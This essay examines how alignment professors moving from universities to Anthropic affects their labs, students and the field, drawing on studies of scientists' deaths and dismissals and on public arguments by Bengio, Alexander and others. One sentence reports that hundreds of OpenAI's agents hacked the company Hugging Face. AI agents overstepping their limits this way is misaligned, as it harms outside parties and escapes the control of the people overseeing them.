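A scientist's absence can also make room for other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies whole areas of research instead of individual co-authors. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and others after an illness. Software grouped related articles into narrow subfields by comparing their wording and keywords. This gave 3,076 subfields in which the dead scientists had worked, and the paper compares them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

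The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in these subfields afterwards, but other scientists published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. This more than offset the collaborators' decline, so the subfields grew relative to the comparison group. Many of the newcomers came from other areas, drew on different earlier research and wrote papers that were unusually likely to be highly cited.

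Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure on that person's own subject, rather than because the stars controlled money or journals. Fewer newcomers arrived where the dead scientist's close collaborators could still influence funding and publication, or where the remaining researchers formed a tight group.

These findings make it harder to count what a university loses when a professor leaves. After 2024, for instance, most new research on debate came from outside NYU, which could be a loss to the university but not to the subject. The findings are not a close parallel, however, because a professor who joins a frontier company remains active in the field and may become more prominent. Someone who was afraid to compete with a famous alignment professor has at least as much reason to be afraid once that professor has a company's computing power.

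### Students whose professors left

The best evidence on students comes from a much worse event, the Nazi dismissal of professors. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. Universities dismissed about 18% of their mathematicians within two years. Göttingen lost more than half, while some departments lost none because the law affected nobody they employed.

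*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used these differences to study everyone who earned a mathematics PhD at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Students' results before and after 1933 could differ for many reasons, so Waldinger compared the change in results at departments that lost professors with the change at those that did not. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. The dismissals sharply lowered that quality in some departments for reasons unrelated to the students' talent.

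If a department's quality was one standard deviation higher, a measure of the typical variation between departments, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. They also received 6.3 more citations over their lifetimes, compared with an average of about 11. The students who suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors, according to Times Higher Education.

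These figures describe a change in the quality of a whole department, not the loss of one supervisor. They also come from a case in which the dismissed mathematicians were almost completely cut off from their students. Most emigrated soon afterwards, and those who stayed in Germany could no longer use university resources. Waldinger thinks it was extremely difficult for them to keep supervising students unofficially. Most of the vacant posts stayed empty for years.

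His two studies together suggest that students depend on the people around them far more than professors do. An established researcher has contacts elsewhere, but a new PhD student may know nobody outside the department. This is a good reason to judge an alignment lab by what happens to its students, even if its remaining professors publish as much as before.

Gofman and Jin studied students in AI itself and used an unusual measure of success, the number of AI start-ups founded by graduates of 84 North American universities. Their sample contained 432 companies and 504 founders who graduated between 2010 and 2018. For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who left each year, then tested whether graduates founded fewer companies after more professors had left.

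Only the departure of tenured professors made a clear difference. A rise of one standard deviation in their departures, four to six years before students graduated, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among those students. The companies they did found raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average. For funding, one standard deviation meant losing an extra 1.2% of the AI faculty a year for three years. A typical university had seven AI professors, so losing one in three years would be a loss about four times as large, and its effect could be considerable if the pattern holds at that scale.

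The most useful result for university labs concerns the timing of departures. Departures one to three years before students graduated, when most were already enrolled, had no clear effect on the number of founders. Gofman and Jin conclude that students who overlapped with a professor had time to learn from them, while those who arrived later did not. The division is rough for PhD students, many of whom would already have started four or five years before graduating. Still, it fits the case of NYU, where Bowman kept advising his existing students but admitted no new ones.

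Professors might instead have taken their best students with them to companies, which would also reduce the number of start-ups. Gofman and Jin consider this less likely because the effect was not strongest for students who knew the professor, as this explanation would predict. They also found no fall in start-ups outside AI, so the affected universities were not getting worse at producing founders in general. The departures did not put off strong applicants either. Among 424 AI students with prestigious PhD fellowships, enrollment at a university did not fall after its professors left.

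Hiring replacements may not fully solve the problem. In an earlier version of the research, as summarised by the AI Index, the harm was greater when universities replaced the scientists who left with untenured professors or people from lower-ranked schools. However, start-ups are a poor measure of alignment research, because a graduate who joined Anthropic's alignment team instead of founding a company would count as a loss in this study.

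### Where new PhDs take jobs

Many trainees would have left universities even if their professors had stayed. Among computer science PhD graduates who had published at major conferences, about 61% of those who finished in 2005 worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. These figures cover all of computer science and include temporary academic jobs such as postdocs. They mostly predate ChatGPT, and the share has probably fallen further in AI since then, as companies have competed harder for researchers.

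Both of the Toronto PhD graduates with known jobs went to companies, which is not surprising. If about half of all graduates leave academia within three years, two out of two would leave about a quarter of the time by chance. It would take a much longer list of trainees to show that a supervisor's move had any effect.

Politics and funding may now influence scientists' decisions to leave academia as much as company salaries do. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a survey in which barely half of young US scientists thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The survey measured intentions, not departures, and was not specifically about AI. But a fall that large would distort any study that compared NYU's students before and after a professor left, unless it had a comparison group facing the same pressures.

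### From deaths and dismissals to a professor on leave

Professors who take leave differ from the scientists in the studies of deaths and dismissals, who died or went into exile. The table shows the direction in which each difference would probably bias an estimate taken from those studies.

| Difference when a professor takes leave for a company | The studies probably |
|---|---|
| Still advises students and writes papers with colleagues | Overstate the university's loss |
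| May return | Overstate the lasting loss |
| Can give colleagues access to company models or data | Overstate the loss |
| Takes trainees along to the company | Understate the university's loss, but less so the field's |
| Keeps the university post occupied | Understate the loss, especially compared with a death |
| Remains a leading figure in the field | Overstate the benefit from newcomers |

For people already in the lab, the most important difference between a professor who joins a company and one who dies or is exiled is probably that they can still work with the professor. Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, for example, worked with Grosse at Anthropic while they were his students. The chance that the professor will return also matters. After a death, co-authors' output took three or four years to fall noticeably, and Duvenaud was back in less than half that time. Bowman has been away for more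 than four years, long enough for a similar decline to appear among his former colleagues.

The occupied post is more serious for future students, because a department can replace a professor who has died but often cannot replace one who is on leave. A long leave therefore resembles the loss of professors in Germany in the 1930s, where posts also stayed empty, though for different reasons, more than it resembles an ordinary death.

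The effect in alignment could be smaller or larger than these estimates. The scientists who died were among the top 5% in the life sciences and had published about 140 papers each, and the co-authors of the most cited scientists lost the most. The departure of a less established professor might have a smaller effect. On the other hand, medicine has thousands of labs, so a researcher who loses one collaborator can look for another. Few universities have even two professors who work mainly on alignment.

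Even if the 5% to 8% estimate applied exactly, the effect would be too small to notice in a small lab's publication list. The NYU group published four alignment papers in 2024, and 8% of four is about a third of a paper. The fall to no identified papers in 2025 and 2026 is far too large to come from colleagues losing Bowman's ideas, so the departures from the group and the halt in recruiting are more likely causes.

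## What the researchers and their critics say about moving

Bowman's 2022 founding post recommended safety jobs at companies including Anthropic, where he was on sabbatical at the time. Most people who have written about such moves have some stake in them, including critics who want to recruit people elsewhere. Their statements are therefore better evidence of motives than of the moves' results.

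### The case for joining a company

In the post, on an NYU site, Bowman described two ways to deal with the risks of powerful AI. The world could stop all research that might lead to it, which would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and give up much of AI's promise. The other option, which he preferred, was to make sure that everyone who built such systems did so responsibly. On that view, safety researchers are most useful close to the dangerous systems. He wrote that where the companies were hiring people for safety, "it seems worth making sure they succeed".

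He also thought the field was badly understaffed. He counted a couple of hundred safety researchers and put their funding at about 0.1% of what went into speeding AI up. He thought even significant regulation in the United States or Europe would probably delay AI progress worldwide by no more than a couple of years.

Other people mostly attribute the moves to access to computing power. It has drawn AI professors to companies for about 15 years, according to 张. Joey Gonzalez, who stayed at Berkeley, said anyone with a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

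Frontier companies now have more AI labour than universities, as well as more chips. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), by Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, cites OpenAI's figures on its own staff. For each day the median researcher there works, AI agents do the equivalent of another 3.1 days. Company researchers also use models months ahead of the public ones.

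Bowman's post does not mention pay. That proves little, because few people would give it as a reason in public.

The models themselves are harder to influence from outside a company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and the written "constitution" meant to guide it. Only the company's staff can rewrite such a document, though academics can criticise it.

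That influence has limits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior scientists, proposed a framework that nobody evaluated, and finally wrote to the chief executive, but Google still signed. Staff may have more say over testing, which is closer to a safety team's usual work than a military contract is. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

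Grosse's clearest statement of purpose predates his company job and does not explain why he took it. In July 2026, Dragan and Bowman both signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. While still at Berkeley, Dragan doubted that progress would lead to general AI soon, so her expectations may have changed.

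The signatories also include Bo Li, Julian Michael and Miles Turpin, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the day of publication. Turpin, who led the NYU study of unfaithful written reasoning, now works on alignment at Meta. Nearly half of the 1,134 people then on the list worked at Anthropic.

Signing the statement showed little dissent, since Anthropic's chief executive signed too and it commits no company to slowing down. The comments that some people added are more revealing, because they show that people inside the companies see some of the same limits on their influence as the critics do. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and has written papers with Bowman, said that safety teams have to "sprint" to prevent new risks every few months and will eventually meet problems that need more time. Jon Wolverton,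 an engineer at Google, thought competition was keeping all the companies' work on catastrophic risks to a minimum.

Urgency is the premise that has changed most since Bowman moved. In 2022 he thought another decade or so of progress could plausibly produce human-like language use, reasoning and planning. That horizon does not clearly favour a company job, because a PhD student who started in 2023 would finish in about 2028 and still have several years to contribute. But Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in his comment on the July statement, wrote that many experts now think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is plausible within two years. If it happens that soon, a student who starts a PhD this year will finish too late to help.

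### The case for staying or going back

Duvenaud made the fullest case for a university post in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said tenure was doing what it was supposed to do by letting him work on a "crazy direction" that most people disagreed with and in which he might not have special expertise. He also said his university encouraged this.

He also thought companies were badly placed to work on his subject, the gradual loss of human control over institutions. Their safety commitments address sudden catastrophes, while slower problems, such as many people having AI girlfriends and boyfriends, are too broad for any one company to handle. He still wanted companies to publish more data on how people use their models, and he praised Anthropic for doing so.

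In an online discussion, Duvenaud wrote that he had spent two years asking people at the major labs to describe in detail a good future with very capable AI, and that almost none of them had thought about it as much as the commenter he was answering. He has an incentive to call the question neglected, since he now studies it for a living, but he had also worked inside one of the companies. With his university institute's support, he held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 to make such speculation more rigorous, as described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

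He had a mixed opinion of Anthropic. He told the founders of Workshop Labs, the start-up he was advising, that their company would be both good and bad for the world in the same ways as Anthropic, because each could point to more reckless competitors but was doing almost the same thing as those competitors.

Gonzalez's reason for expecting colleagues not to return hardly applied to Duvenaud, whose new subject needed little computing power. A professor whose experiments need the largest models would give up much more by returning to a university. Bowman planned such experiments for his NYU group, which may partly explain why his leave has lasted so long.

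The departures also affect what the remaining academics believe. Duvenaud said his colleagues who took very capable AI seriously were "all at labs". He named Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, and said many of his own former students were at Anthropic, xAI and Google, which suggests that some of his untraced former students went to frontier companies. He called the effect of the departures "evaporative cooling", since the people left in machine learning were, in his view, mostly dismissive. If he is right, a new student at Toronto has fewer possible supervisors and meets fewer people who would encourage work on alignment. He acknowledged hearing the same scepticism from philosophers, economists and the general public, so the departures can't be its only cause.

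Bowman's career is a good argument for keeping researchers in classrooms. He told his former adviser Chris Potts, in Stanford's *Podcast episode: Sam Bowman* (2023), that he started at Stanford studying the sound systems of languages. Early results with neural networks and a guest lecture by Richard Socher drew him into computing. His best-known student project, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs for testing whether models understand language, began when one of his advisers casually remarked that he could build the data himself. Appointment records and publication lists would not show such a remark, and an adviser who works in another city has fewer chances to make one.

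The same project shows that academics can sometimes get a company's money without joining it. Google paid for the data after a short proposal and a few pilot examples, and approved the request so quickly that Potts thought they should have asked for much more. But a company can give money for crowdworkers more easily than it can give access to an unreleased model.

Chandar and Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, turned down company jobs and argue that society needs people who understand AI and do not work for its makers. They warn that as professors and students leave, expertise is collecting in a "Silicon Tower", and the public may lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build. They agree with those who favor moving that company staff see the best systems first, and they accept that staying has drawbacks. These drawbacks are probably smaller for an economist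 or a lawyer than for someone who trains models to debate.

According to 张, Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that Western countries become less able to compete in open models when leading researchers join companies with closed ones. Her argument also serves her own institution, since as dean she has to recruit and keep professors. The objection applies more strongly to Koyejo's move than to Bowman's, because one of Koyejo's students built a major open model, while Bowman's group mainly published methods and data.

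### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He said that because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, he had played down the dangers for years, until ChatGPT made them impossible for him to play down. He suspected some of his readers were doing the same.

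He granted that company employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, but objected that their safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with a company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use such a system morally. He did not expect adequate regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

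Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit that he founded and Duvenaud advises. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His call is therefore not quite an argument for universities, although a large non-profit could offer professors more computing power than a university and some of the same independence.

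He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon said colleagues there had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible. He saw little of the company in his four months there, but he also gave up his equity to speak. Anthropic's stock takes six months to vest, and he left before he owned any, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still held stock in OpenAI, his previous employer.

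In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) gave similar reasons for joining METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. He argued that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an equally serious incident. Benton left one safety job for another, so his departure may have moved safety work out of Anthropic without reducing the total.

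At the end of October, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* (2026), a long reply to this way of thinking. "SURA" is his abbreviation for the position that people, companies and countries should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he wants a backup plan in case the race continues. Under that plan, the safety-minded companies would stay ahead, agree to stop shortly before superintelligence, and use their lead to do alignment research with the most advanced models available. They could wait longer if their nearest competitor was further behind, but they would achieve much less in that time if the best alignment researchers had already resigned.

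Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to win the race, because both plans assume that "we" are the good side and should therefore build dangerous AI first. He said he had only medium confidence in any of this. His objection is to the companies' strategy, and a researcher could accept it and still think that someone has to test the models being built now.

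A more practical argument appeared in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*. One contributor thought the main reason to quit was the chance of having more impact elsewhere, but added that Coxon's resignation had also been useful because it prompted colleagues to reveal their views. One colleague said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A resignation can therefore reveal what colleagues think as well as deprive a company of a worker, though each further resignation probably reveals less.

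For Bowman or Dragan, leaving a company would be easier than for most of its staff, because their universities have kept posts for them.

### Who would have done each job instead

Most of the disagreement comes down to what would have happened otherwise. Let *C* be the value of the professor's alignment work at the company and *c* the value of what the next-best candidate would have done there. Let *U* be what the professor would have produced at the university, including trained students, and *u* what the university gets in the professor's absence. The net effect of the move is

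(*C* − *c*) − (*U* − *u*)

The numbers below are invented. In every row, the professor produces 10 units of value at the company and 6 at the university.

| Situation | *C* − *c* | *U* − *u* | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had a close substitute, and nobody covers the university work | 10 − 9 = 1 | 6 − 0 = 6 | −5 |
| The company had no close substitute, and nobody covers the university work | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 0 = 6 | +1 |
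| The company had a close substitute, and colleagues cover most of the university work | 10 − 9 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 |

So showing that a professor can do more at a company is not enough. The table, however, leaves out what the rejected candidate does next. If that person does alignment work worth 4 units elsewhere, every net figure rises by 4, and only the first remains negative.

The public record contains the most information about *U* and *u*. Bowman's absence seems to have caused the largest loss of the three, because he stopped admitting students and his colleagues make up for only part of that loss. Duvenaud was away for a much shorter time, and Grosse never stopped taking students.

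There is less evidence about whom Anthropic could have hired instead, because it does not publish lists of the people it turned down. Grosse was probably the hardest of the three to replace, because the influence function study relied on his own methods and on two students who already knew them. Duvenaud managed a team that built evaluations, a job further from his earlier research, and another experienced manager might have done it nearly as well. Bowman joined when the field was so small that good substitutes were scarce. They should be easier to find now, which weakens the case for his staying at Anthropic more than the case for his having joined.

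The largest open question is whether safety work inside a company makes the world safer. Bengio's argument implies that *C* could be negative if the work mainly helps a company ship models sooner, in which case a more talented researcher would do more harm than a weaker one. Alexander's implies that *C* could be enormous, but only if the companies stop at the right moment. The three professors' papers and appointments don't test either claim. They also don't show how soon powerful AI will arrive, which determines whether students admitted today will have time to make a difference.

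The three professors published papers during their time with Anthropic, which is somewhat reassuring about freedom to publish. But outsiders see only what a company allows to be published. Carlsmith showed even a personal essay about his career to the communications staff of his old and new employers before he published it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

### Two posts and a conflict of interest

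A dual appointment like Grosse's seems to offer much of the benefit of both jobs while keeping *U* − *u* small. If either job became intolerable, he could leave it without starting over.

The obvious objection is that a professor paid by a company may go easy on it. Students may also drift towards questions that suit the company. The conflict of interest is most serious when the professor advises governments. Toronto expected Grosse and Duvenaud, as holders of its institute chairs, to share their findings with policymakers, who might well have to regulate Anthropic.

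Stock makes this worse, because its value depends on the company's success long after the job ends. No one has confirmed whether any of the three professors holds Anthropic stock. If they received it on the six-month terms Axios described for Coxon, some would have vested during Duvenaud's sixteen months at the company and Bowman's four years.

Defenders can reply that policymakers need advice from people who have seen how frontier models are built, and that hardly anyone has seen this without being paid for it. A warning can also be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Grosse's job at Anthropic would make him more believable if he said the company's models were dangerous, but less believable if he said they were safe.

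Disclosure helps listeners make that adjustment. Grosse and his university are both open about his job at Anthropic, but neither has said publicly whether the company can review his university papers. If a university page leaves out a company job, as NYU's entry for Pavel Izmailov does, a prospective student may not know to ask about it.
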